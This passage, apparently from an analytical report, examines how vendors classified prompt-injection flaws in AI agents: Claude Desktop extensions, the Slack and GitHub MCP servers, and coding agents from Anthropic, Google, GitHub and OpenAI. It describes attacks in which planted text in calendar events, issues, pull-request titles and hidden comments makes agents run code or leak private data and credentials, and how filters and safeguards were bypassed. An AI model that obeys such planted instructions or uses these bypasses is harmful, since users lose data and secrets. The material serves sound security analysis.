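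Neither Koi's report nor the magazine's article mentions a CVE. The flaws would easily have qualified for CVEs, since Anthropic had confirmed an error in its own software. But Anthropic could not yet assign CVEs itself, and they were less necessary than usual because extensions from its directory update automatically by default. A company that had distributed its own copy of an extension still had to install the new version by hand, and a CVE would have helped its security team find the old one.

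### LayerX's calendar event

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that needs no coding error in any extension. The researchers connected Claude to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the computer. They created a calendar event with instructions in ordinary English to download and run some code. When they asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude used Desktop Commander to carry out the instructions.

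LayerX argued that a human assistant would have taken this request to be about scheduling. It said the flaw was that Claude could pass text from a low-risk connector to a tool that can run programs, with no fixed safeguard between them. Both tools worked as advertised, as did the invoice and email tools in the Larkfield example.

According to LayerX, the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. The company did not explain how it arrived at these figures or say how many of the users had connected both a calendar and a tool that runs commands, so the number exposed to this particular attack may have been much smaller.

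LayerX also gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10, the maximum. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told the press that he assigned the score himself. BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE* attributes the score to the researchers and notes that the flaw has no CVE.

The security vendor Geordie AI thought the score too high. Its *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* puts the severity between 7.6 and 8.0, because the user has to set up both tools and then ask Claude to act on the calendar. Geordie compared it with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that scored 10 because an attacker could exploit it just by sending a request. The correction is fair. LayerX called the attack "zero-click", which is true only in the sense that the victim never has to open the invitation. But a score near 8 is still high and close to the 8.9 that Anthropic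 confirmed for its own extensions, so severity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic fixed one problem and declined to fix the other.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not dispute that the attack worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic told LayerX the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attackers and attacks its product is meant to withstand. Anthropic described the MCP feature in Claude Desktop as "a local development tool that operates within the user's own environment". It said users choose which servers to run and grant them the permissions that determine what they can reach.

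An Anthropic spokesperson said that the victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". The company advised people to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* quotes a company statement that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the computer's existing security controls.

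Paz answered that AI companies need users to give these tools deep access but don't consider themselves responsible when an attacker exploits it. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that would make clear who secures each layer. CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) also reports his objection that Claude's extensions didn't ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. Paz said he had tested Microsoft's Copilot and two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that all three did ask.

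If that comparison is sound, it is good evidence that a vendor can add a confirmation step at this point without ruining the product. But LayerX's report contains no details of the tests. If Paz had turned off Claude's prompts and left the other products' prompts on, he was comparing the products' settings more than their designs.

The outside experts whom CSO Online consulted disagreed about the blame:

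- Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said that agents exist to chain actions together, so this was "the architecture, not a bug". He wanted businesses to control which extensions their staff use, though he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries.
- Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, spread the fault widely. The industry has no common standard for an AI system's permissions, he said, and no single company can fix what nobody has defined.
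- Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejected the idea that such flaws come with autonomous agents. He blamed a young software company that had moved into an area whose risks it did not understand.
- Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber called the attack a predictable result of linking a harmless data source to a tool that runs code "without a confirmation gate".

The hardest criticism for Anthropic to answer came from Lambros, who pointed out that the company had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming assistant, but then released Desktop Extensions without one. Anthropic therefore could not easily argue that agents have to run unsandboxed.

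Geordie was more sympathetic to Anthropic. It considered stopping Claude from chaining tools, separating the tools' privileges, and solving prompt injection, and found each fix either destructive or beyond current technology. Yet the same analysis recommends that a person always authorise code execution, which would have interrupted LayerX's attack and requires no new technology. Anthropic says that Claude Desktop does request authorisation, and that the user in this scenario had turned those requests off.

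### What the user had to install and approve

Anthropic's argument closely resembles the CVE rule that a well-documented change by an authorised user should not count as a vulnerability. LayerX's attack did require some changes by the user, but it also relied on conditions that came with the product.

| Condition for the attack | Before the user changes anything | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude can read the calendar | Off until the user enables it and signs in to Google | User |
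| A tool can run commands | Absent until the user installs one | User |
| That tool runs without asking | Claude asks first, by Anthropic's account | User |
| The tool has no sandbox | Built in, unless the user isolates the whole application | Anthropic |
| Calendar text can lead to a command with no extra check | Built in | Anthropic |

The classification depends mostly on the approval setting. According to a 2025 guide from the Model Context Protocol project, Claude Desktop requests approval before every file operation. LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared, but did not specify which permissions it had granted beforehand. Both accounts can be true if the researchers had already allowed Desktop Commander to run without approval, which would have removed the control most likely to stop the attack. If Claude skipped the prompt on a fresh installation, the behaviour was a default,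 and LayerX would have the stronger case under the CVE rules. A test on a clean machine would settle the question, but neither company published one.

Even if Anthropic is right about the setting, a user who lets Desktop Commander run without approval prompts is probably thinking of their own requests, such as tidying a folder. They may not expect the permission to cover commands from a stranger's calendar invitation.

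In December 2025, Anthropic's *Getting started with local MCP servers on Claude Desktop* told users that they could install extensions "as easily as browser extensions" and pick from "Anthropic-reviewed tools". It did not warn about planted instructions or mention that these extensions, unlike browser extensions, run without a sandbox.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Getting started with custom connectors using remote MCP* already advised users to reserve "Allow always" for trusted tools. But that page was about servers on the internet, and Desktop Commander runs on the user's own computer, so someone installing it had no particular reason to read the page. Anthropic would therefore find "well documented" the hardest part of the CVE rule to satisfy.

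### Whether the marketplace changes the answer

Most people get extensions from a directory that Anthropic runs inside Claude Desktop. When Anthropic launched the directory, it promised one-click installation with "no searching GitHub or vetting code" and said that its team reviewed submissions for quality and security. It also said it wanted to make MCP servers accessible to non-developers. About seven months later, it was calling the feature a local development tool and recommending the same caution as for other third-party software.

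Anthropic's directory listing for *Desktop Commander*, the tool in LayerX's test, has an "Add to Claude" button, advertises "full terminal control", and presents the extension as a way to bridge gaps in technical skill. The listing was there by September 2026 but may not have been in February. A person who needs help with the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, is unlikely to know the risks of letting calendar content reach it.

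Anthropic made an even broader promise to businesses in *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions*, which states that extensions "eliminate the traditional tradeoff between security and usability". Businesses can restrict their staff to a list of permitted extensions. But Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* explains that the list is off by default, and that staff can install anything in the directory until an owner turns it on.

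In Anthropic's defence, reviewing an extension is different from guaranteeing that it is safe in combination with every other extension. A reviewer could have read all of Desktop Commander's code and found nothing wrong, because running commands is its purpose. Anthropic's earlier terms for the directory also tried to limit its legal risk by requiring developers to compensate it for any claims arising from their servers, but those terms gave users no information.

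The amount of review behind a listing has also varied. According to Anthropic's *Review criteria*, by mid-2026 the company automatically scanned each new connector and gave it the lighter "Community" label by default. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory Claude Desktop Extensions Tool Chaining Vulnerability* warns that marketplace distribution may lead people to assume more vetting than has taken place.

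Although the marketplace does not make Desktop Commander defective, it weakens the claim that users knowingly accepted the risk, because Anthropic had encouraged them to rely on its judgment. The better argument is that the vulnerability is in Claude Desktop itself, since only Anthropic can add a check between reading the calendar and running the command.

### Anthropic's position since February

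Anthropic's later publications support parts of LayerX's case. Anthropic (2026) told the US standards agency NIST in March that agent security is "a property of the whole system, not just the model". It argued that the software running the agent and the environment around that software determine how much damage a successful injection can do. In Claude Desktop, Anthropic supplies that software and decides whether extensions run in a sandbox.

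The letter also warned of "consent fatigue", in which people get used to clicking through requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May, reported that Claude Code users had approved about 93% of permission prompts. A granted permission is therefore poor evidence that the user considered the decision. This also weakens the case for LayerX's minimum demand, that Claude get the user's informed consent before sending calendar data to a tool that runs code, because one more prompt might not have helped much.

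Anthropic addressed this problem in Claude Code with a sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. For Cowork, an agent for general office work, it used a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the agent from the real one, because it reasoned that office workers can't be expected to judge technical commands. Cowork at first ran local MCP servers there too, but Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed other programs on the user's computer.

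With that change, Anthropic had extended its position on Claude Desktop to Cowork three months after the LayerX report. In both products, it now treats a local server like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow. Anthropic defended local tools partly by arguing that a user can read the code and stay on one version. That is true of a server installed by hand, but extensions from Anthropic's directory update automatically by default. Automatic updates delivered the fixes for the flaws Koi reported, but they also mean that a user may be running a different version from the one they inspected.

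Anthropic has continued to fix flaws in Claude Desktop that it considers its own responsibility. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* describes a type of link that opened the application and submitted an attacker's prompt before the user could review it. If the user had also installed Anthropic's extension for working with files, the attack could lead to code execution. In version 1.1.2321, Anthropic changed the application so that such a link only fills in the prompt and the user has to send it, but it did not change the extension's access to files.

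The difference from LayerX's case seems to be who made the request. The malicious link gave Claude a prompt that the user had never sent, whereas with the calendar event the user had sent a real but vague request and the attacker supplied the details. Anthropic enforces a boundary around the user's prompt, but it has not committed to enforcing one between tools that the user has approved. It took a similar position when OX Security reported a different route to code execution through MCP.

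Customers have gained some control since then. By July 2026 Anthropic was offering documentation of Claude Desktop's threat model through its Trust Center, a site for security documents. By August, owners of an organisation's account could set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for all staff, and individuals could not override the choice. These settings partly address Geordie's complaint that Anthropic had made users responsible for their configuration without giving them enough ways to manage it. However, they still apply to one tool at a time and do not track whether a command began as text in someone else's calendar invitation.

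Anthropic has announced no fix for the path LayerX described. In December 2026, its help page on local servers still compared extensions to browser extensions and offered "Anthropic-reviewed tools". Anthropic had updated the page's directions for finding the settings menu but had not added a warning about planted instructions.

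## The Slack and GitHub MCP servers: leaks through legitimate tools

The Claude Desktop disputes were mostly about the host. Two reports from late May 2025 concerned MCP servers, neither of them malicious. Anthropic had written one that let an assistant read and post Slack messages, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had written the other for working with code repositories. An attacker could plant text that made an assistant send them private data through either server. The Slack leak received a CVE but no official fix. No one has pointed to a CVE for the GitHub leak, but GitHub later added several protections to its server.

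### How a link preview carried data out of Slack

When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack automatically visits the page before anyone clicks and shows a preview under the message. This feature is called "unfurling". A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read that text in the site's visit logs.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such a leak in *Security Advisory*, published on his blog, Embrace The Red. He asked Claude Desktop to summarise a document and post the summary for his team. Text planted in the document told Claude to copy the latest message from a different Slack channel into a link to a site he controlled. Claude posted the link in a private channel, and when Slack fetched it to generate a preview, the request sent the message to his site.

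In another demonstration, Rehberger hid instructions in a source-code file by writing them in invisible characters, which a model can still read. The instructions caused Claude Code to leak a secret key from a developer's computer by the same route. He noted that Anthropic does not consider it a vulnerability when the model follows instructions hidden this way.

### Why the one-channel limit mattered

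Restricting the server to a single private channel does not prevent this leak, because the preview gives the attacker the data without their joining the channel. Model Context Protocol's *Slack MCP Server*, the documentation for the package, describes an optional setting "to limit channel access", and Slack's own permissions can also keep an app out of a channel. With such a limit in place, an administrator could reasonably decide to let the assistant post without asking each time, since the worst apparent risk is that a manipulated assistant posts something embarrassing in front of a few colleagues.

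People confine an assistant to a private channel to control who receives what it writes, and the leak defeated that purpose. Anthropic could have replied, accurately, that the limit held in a literal sense, since the server posted only where the administrator permitted and Slack contacted the outside site. However, under the CVE rules, a limit described in the product's own documentation comes close to an explicit security policy.

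Slack is also hard to blame, because previews are useful to people and any program that posts a message can turn them off. Anthropic's server did not use that option, even though in 2024, before MCP existed, Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* had described the leak and the settings that prevent it.

### Anthropic's reply and VulnCheck's CVE

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server on 29 May, which meant it would no longer maintain the code. Embrace The Red calls it unclear whether the two were related. Model Context Protocol lists a dozen other reference servers as archived, so the archiving may have been part of a planned clear-out that happened to follow the report.

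After further discussion, Anthropic told Rehberger that it did not object to him publishing. By his account, Anthropic neither argued that the leak fell outside its threat model nor agreed to fix it. He also concluded that Anthropic would not publish a CVE. Anthropic could not yet assign one itself, but it could have asked another organisation to.

The security company VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-34072. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) gives the publication date as 2 July and describes the flaw as a data-exfiltration vulnerability in Anthropic's "deprecated" Slack server. The record is about the server rather than Claude or Slack, although the attack also needed a model that followed the planted text and a chat service that fetched the link.

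VulnCheck rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Rehberger's own score of 7.5 seems more accurate. VulnCheck assumed that the attack needs no action by the user and could seriously damage the integrity and availability of other systems. The demonstrations showed only a loss of confidentiality, and in both, the user first asked the assistant to read a malicious file. A separate assessment in the CVE record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), rates the technical impact as "partial" and the exploit as impossible to automate.

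The two companies that catalogued the flaw also classified it differently. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists it under improper input validation and exposure of sensitive information. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting Affecting @modelcontextprotocol/server-slack package* (2025) uses CWE-1427, the category specific to language models. A count of prompt-injection CVEs by category would therefore depend on which company's labels it used.

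### What became of the Slack server's code

Rehberger published a two-line patch that turned off link and media previews. Anthropic never released it, and Snyk lists no fixed version of the package. According to the archive notice, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, the code will receive no security updates and people use it at their own risk.

People kept downloading the package after the CVE and the deprecation warning. It had more than 14,000 weekly downloads when Rehberger wrote his advisory and 19,728 by September 2025, when its page already carried the warning. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

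Anthropic could have defended itself by saying that the Slack server was a reference server, meant for developers to learn from. One version of the reference servers' security policy, published by Model Context Protocol, makes the whole repository ineligible for vulnerability reports. But the Slack package came with a ready-made configuration for Claude Desktop and one-click installation buttons for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Administrators who read a general statement that the code is educational would also not learn from it that a private channel can leak.

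The software company Zencoder now maintains a successor, *slack-mcp-server*. Zencoder says it contains Anthropic's original code and lists the main changes, including a newer developer kit and better error handling. The list doesn't mention link previews, so anyone moving to the successor should check how it posts messages. A scanner that searches for the old package by name would not flag the new one, even if it had inherited the flaw.

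More generally, Rehberger advised using servers made by the company behind the product, since that company is more likely to keep patching them. This became possible for Slack in February 2026, when the company announced an official MCP server (Slack, 2026).

### How a public issue exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published *GitHub MCP Exploited* on 26 May 2025, the day before Rehberger contacted Anthropic. In it, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner considered a developer with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an "issue", such as a bug report, in a public repository.

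In their demonstration, a stranger's issue contained instructions for AI agents. The developer asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues. Claude read the malicious one, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, where the attacker could read it. The leak included the names of private projects and the developer's salary and plan to move to South America.

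Invariant acknowledged Claude Desktop's confirmation prompts but argued that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The GitHub server's users had less of an excuse for this than the Slack server's users, who had a reason to think unsupervised posting was safe because the server limited which channels the agent could use. Nothing in the GitHub server gave them reason to think an agent with access to private code could safely write in public unsupervised.

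On the other hand, the GitHub user did not have to combine products from different companies to create the risk. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* pointed out that GitHub's server alone supplied all three parts of his "lethal trifecta", because it could read private repositories, bring in text from strangers and publish the result. The invoice server in the Larkfield example could not read or send email, so its author could blame the combination more easily than GitHub could.

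### Whether GitHub could have patched its server

Invariant's post opens by announcing a critical vulnerability "with the official GitHub MCP server", but it also says that the leak was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself" and that GitHub alone could not resolve it with a server-side patch. Both sides of the classification question can therefore quote the post.

The GitHub MCP server doesn't receive the conversation behind a request to read a private repository, so it can't distinguish a request the developer wanted from one the agent made because of a stranger's issue. Both use the same valid credentials. Changing the model would not reliably help either, because Invariant's attack worked on Claude 4 Opus, which was then a new model with extensive safety training.

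This shows that the server can't recognise the attack, but it could still limit the damage, since it can see which repositories an agent reads and where it writes. Invariant's main recommendation, to let an agent work with only one repository per session, requires only that information. Invariant offered a product that enforces such a rule from outside the server, so it had a commercial reason to favour a solution there. GitHub could have built a similar rule into the server in 2025, although the July 2026 revision of MCP has made that more awkward by removing sessions from the protocol.

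Invariant's post records no public response from GitHub to the report. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page by an individual developer, found neither a vendor response nor a CVE. According to the same page, a reproduction of the attack filed with the project in August 2025 went stale without an official reply.

GitHub did change the product, however. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the remote version of its server would scan tool requests involving public repositories and block any that contained secrets, such as access tokens. GitHub warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. It also added "lockdown mode", an optional setting that withholds public repository content written by people who lack permission to change the code.

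The table compares these measures with the remedies open to users and hosts.

| Measure | Who has to act | Would it have stopped Invariant's demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent access to one repository only | User | Yes |
| Enforce one repository per session | Host, or a filter between host and server | Yes |
| Block secrets in tool requests | GitHub; on by default | No, because a salary is not an access token |
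| Remove hidden text | GitHub; on by default | No, because the instructions were in plain view |
| Lockdown mode | GitHub built it; the user turns it on | Probably |

The "probably" is there because GitHub said in its announcement that lockdown mode covers the tools for reading individual issues, pull requests and their comments, but did not mention the tools that list or search issues. An agent that received the malicious text through one of those tools might still have been exposed.

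Lockdown mode also has a drawback. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called an early proposal for this kind of filter "interesting but crude" because it would hide many useful contributions. Open-source projects depend on bug reports from strangers, so it is fair to make the filter optional. Rehberger's two-line patch for Slack did not have this drawback.

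### Stopping the leak without recognising the attack

GitHub has since worked on a more selective approach called information-flow control. It labels data and checks where the data may go, without trying to decide whether text is malicious. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains the rules for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs AI agents automatically inside repositories.

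Each piece of data has a secrecy label, which records where it came from, and an integrity label, which records how far to trust it. An agent cleared to read a private repository carries that repository's secrecy label. It may write only to places with the same label, which excludes public repositories. Under a full version of these rules, the agent in Invariant's demonstration could not have opened its pull request, regardless of what the stranger wrote in the issue.

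GitHub has so far enforced only half of this. The product can hide content from people with too little standing in a project, but it tracks secrecy without enforcing it, and GitHub Next acknowledges that the filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". GitHub's MCP server had similar labels by May 2026. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the package only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them. This partly supports Invariant's claim, because the server can label data as private, but enforcement requires a component that can see the agent's other actions.

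The same method could have caught the Slack leak. In its account of information-flow control, Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. A message containing such a link would then count as a public disclosure even in a private Slack channel, which more accurately describes what the link preview does.

### Where "independently fixable" fails as an explanation

The obvious explanation for the different treatment is that the Slack leak could be fixed in the server alone. Two lines of code would have stopped the data from leaking automatically, without changing Claude, Slack or anyone's permissions. Planted text could still have made Claude post the link, but the data would have reached the attacker only if a colleague clicked on it. The GitHub leak depended on broad permissions, text from both trusted and untrusted people, and a model that followed planted instructions.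 Preventing it would have meant taking away something users wanted or making the model reliably refuse such instructions, which nobody knew how to guarantee.

This helps explain why VulnCheck could easily name a product. But as a test of whether a vulnerability exists, it is stricter than the CVE rules, which use independent fixes only to count vulnerabilities.

The difficulty of the fix also doesn't explain what the vendors did. Anthropic left its code unpatched even though the fix was simple, while GitHub kept adding defences against a hard problem. Anthropic's decision had more to do with ownership, because it had stopped maintaining the server. The CVE came from an outside company, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic accepted the classification.

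How the researchers presented their findings probably mattered too. Rehberger named the faulty component and supplied a patch. Invariant said the code of GitHub's server was sound, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the attack didn't exploit a bug in it. A CNA that wanted to list that server as the affected product would have had to contradict the researchers who found the leak.

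Whether a vendor broke a promise explains how these cases were classified better than whether the flaw could be fixed. The Slack server offered a limit that failed to contain the data. In May 2025, GitHub made no comparable promise about what an agent using its server would do with a stranger's issue. It made one when it introduced lockdown mode, and a failure of that promise did receive a CVE. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* describes an error in versions of the server that several users shared. The server set up its lockdown checks with the first user's access and then reused that access for everyone else. OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) gives the flaw a medium score of 6.0 and lists version 1.1.2 as the fix.

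That error was also easy to fix independently, so it does not fully separate the two explanations. The idea of a promise also has a weakness, because GitHub's customers could reasonably say that "private" is already a promise, and that no stranger should be able to get a private repository published by filing a bug report. If an implicit policy counts, Invariant's leak violated one. GitHub's strongest answer is that the user had authorised the agent both to read the private code and to write in public.

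In July 2026, Noma Labs, the research arm of the company that had reported the Kong flaw, showed that an issue in a public repository could make an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows post the contents of a private one. Noma called the attack GitLost and tested it on its own repositories. GitHub supplied the system running the agent this time, so it could not say that the fix belonged in another company's host. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reported that GitHub's safeguards blocked the malicious request at first, but a slight change of wording got past them.

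Even then, the label depended on who had granted the access. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* attributed the flaw to the product, while Expert Insights described a workflow with excessive permissions and noted that GitHub's guidance already recommended keeping them minimal. Noma proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added it when the findings came out, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. GitHub could more credibly call this a documented integration risk if it had published that warning.

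## Coding agents on GitHub: stolen credentials and three vendors' replies

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan showed that text planted on GitHub could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal the credentials of the projects they worked on. He named the attack "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked machines. All three companies confirmed his findings and paid him, but none published an advisory or issued a CVE.

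The attack used GitHub both to deliver the planted text, in pull requests, issues and comments, and to send out the stolen credentials. It needed no third-party MCP server, but the classification question is the same as for the GitHub MCP server. An outsider writes text in a field intended for outside contributions, and an agent with valid access follows it. The vendor then has to decide whether its product was defective or the person who set it up had accepted the risk.

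These agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something happens in a repository. Opening an issue can start an agent, so there may be nobody present to refuse a suspicious request. The only person who has consented is the owner who set up the automation, perhaps months earlier.

### How the agents exposed the credentials

An automated workflow usually holds a few secrets, such as a key for paid access to the AI model and a token that lets the agent act on GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's write-up, explains how each agent exposed them.

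Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It pasted the pull request's title directly into Claude's instructions, placed no limits on Claude's tools, and gave the commands Claude ran access to the workflow's secrets. Guan used a malicious title to make Claude collect the secrets and post them under the pull request as a "security finding". They also appeared in the workflow's log, where an attacker could read them without leaving anything visible in the discussion.

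Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action. They used a GitHub issue and its comments to make Gemini post its full key publicly.

The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent required a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person could not see the instructions because they were in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display. Guan also got past three defences that GitHub had added outside the model. A filter removed secrets from the commands Copilot ran, but the commands could still read them from Copilot's main program and its MCP server. A scanner checked outgoing code for tokens but missed those in a different encoding. A firewall restricted which sites the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub.

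Under the CVE rules, evading an "inherently imperfect" defence should not normally count as a vulnerability. That would cover evading the scanner, since no scanner recognises every encoding. The rule is harder to apply to the filter, which failed for a specific reason that GitHub could fix without changing how the model handles planted text.

### What each vendor did

trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, a blog post, dates the Anthropic case to November 2025 and the Copilot case to March 2026. The rest of the table follows Guan's account, with Google's change from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and the last row from The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

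| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | Before 15 April 2026, when Guan published | March 2026 |
| Severity | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | No score in Guan's account | No score; at first "Informative", meaning no action needed |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Change | Blocked one command; added security considerations to the documentation | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions | None announced; said it was exploring further restrictions |
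| CVE or advisory | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Anthropic rated the flaw critical but told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The two statements are compatible, since a severe flaw can fall outside a vendor's threat model. But that position is awkward for a tool meant to check other people's code for security risks.

Anthropic's fix was also narrow. It blocked the command Guan had used to list running programs, but Guan pointed out that another common command reveals the same information. He told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass, and that the underlying problem was giving a review tool more access than it needed. He criticized Google on similar grounds, because its new warnings left Gemini with the same tools as before.

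GitHub first closed the report, saying the issue was known and that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the filter's code, which showed that GitHub had tried to keep these secrets away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and a known consequence of the current design. This description is close to "documented integration risk", but a company can know about a limitation without having told its customers.

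Guan's explanation partly supports the vendors. He wrote that "the prompt injection here is not a bug", because agents have to read issues and pull requests to do their work. He blamed the decision to keep powerful tools and secrets in the same environment as untrusted text. Each vendor had made that decision in its own product, or at least made it easy.

### What a bounty concedes

A vendor that pays a bounty accepts that the report was real and useful enough to reward under its programme's rules, and usually that the researcher behaved properly. Payment does not mean that the vendor agrees the reported behaviour meets the CVE definition, or that it has promised to fix the problem completely or tell customers.

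GitHub told Guan that the report had "sparked some great internal discussions" and offered the $500 as thanks, but maintained that the exposure followed from the design. Treating that payment as an admission of a vulnerability would be unfair. Anthropic's payment is better evidence of one, because it came with a critical score and a change to the code. A researcher could argue that Anthropic had judged its own product to be vulnerable and that other CNAs should accept that judgment. Anthropic could answer that it had only scored a report for its bounty programme.

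The amounts paid don't help to classify the flaws, because GitHub paid five times as much for a flaw it called a limitation as Anthropic paid for one it called critical.

Anthropic also paid a bounty for an ordinary access-control error in Claude Code GitHub Actions, a more general tool than Security Review, but no CVE appeared. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how the flaw could let an attacker compromise any repository using the tool, including Anthropic's own. The tool was supposed to respond only to people with permission to change the code. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also let through any account whose name marked it as a bot, and anyone can register one. Anthropic scored the issues 7.8.

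RyotaK's finding was an easy case for a CVE because Anthropic's tool failed to enforce its own rule about who could start it. Microsoft (2026) reported a related finding, that the same tool could expose workflow secrets when it read untrusted GitHub content. According to trackr.live, neither finding received a CVE, so the difficulty of classifying prompt injection cannot fully explain the missing CVEs.

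Anthropic was not yet a CNA, but it could already obtain CVEs through GitHub. It did so in June 2026 for a flaw that another researcher had found in Claude Code.

### Novee Security's findings

That researcher, Elad Meged of Novee Security, presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with the default configuration. He found a flaw in Claude Code, then two more, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one.

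The outcomes below come from Witts's account, Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*, and a Korean news report by 송 (2026) in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*.

| Finding | What the vendor changed | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command checker approved a command that could start another program | Anthropic took away the agent's access to the command line | None |
| Claude Code could read secrets with commands that needed no approval | Anthropic patched it | None of its own |
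| Claude Code could leak secrets through download counts on another site | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI failed to enforce its command restrictions and to isolate secrets | Google fixed it in version 0.39.1 and changed how automated runs decide what to trust | CVE-2026-12537, for a flaw in the program that starts the sandbox |
| One Codex run could write instructions that the next run obeyed | OpenAI separated the runs and added guidance | None |

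Witts writes that the vendors patched all the flaws, but 송 finds no public version that fixes the first Claude Code flaw. Both may be right, because Anthropic could block the attack by removing the command line from the workflow without releasing a corrected checker.

The flaw that received a CVE involved Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Claude Code could open any page there without asking, including files an attacker had uploaded, even when the user had restricted Claude's tools. Hugging Face publishes each file's download count, so an attacker could make Claude request particular files and work out a secret from the changes in the counts. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official CVE record, lists Claude Code as the affected product and attributes the flaw to an overly permissive list of approved sites.

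This attack also depended on planted text, according to the record. Anthropic nevertheless treated it as a vulnerability in the application, which fits the CVE rule on defaults that an attacker can exploit directly. But Claude Code Security Review had shipped with no tool restrictions, which also sounds like an exploitable default. It would be strange to assign a CVE to a flawed restriction but address the lack of any restriction only in the documentation.

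The severity of the Hugging Face flaw is also disputed. The CVE record gives a score of 6.0, while Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking site, shows a score of 9.1 from the US government's database. The scores are not directly comparable because they use different versions of the scale, and they also rest on different assumptions. The 9.1 score is based on the attacker being able to alter data as well as read it. The CVE record describes only a leak, so the assumption behind the 6.0 score is better.

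Google was willing to break customers' existing setups to fix the problems Novee reported, whereas after Guan's report it had only added text to the prompt. It rated Novee's Gemini CLI findings 10.0, the maximum, and published an advisory. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Google had warned customers that some automated workflows might fail silently until they updated their lists of permitted tools.

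One part of the Gemini finding closely resembles Guan's attack on Copilot. Google had removed secrets from the commands the agent ran, but those commands could still read them from the main program. GitHub called this kind of exposure a known consequence of its design, while Google included it in work it rated 10.0. The two responses aren't fully comparable, because Google's score also covered flaws that let an attacker run programs. Even so, Google's redesign is evidence that customers don't have to accept this kind of exposure.

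OpenAI's position was closer to GitHub's. 송 reports that, according to Novee, OpenAI said the Codex sandbox had behaved exactly as documented. OpenAI changed its own workflow and told customers to treat instruction files in a repository as untrusted input. That is reasonable if the mistake was in how OpenAI had set up two runs in one repository, but Underhill notes that customers with similar setups may still be vulnerable. They have no new version to install, so they depend on reading the guidance.

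### The "working as designed" reply

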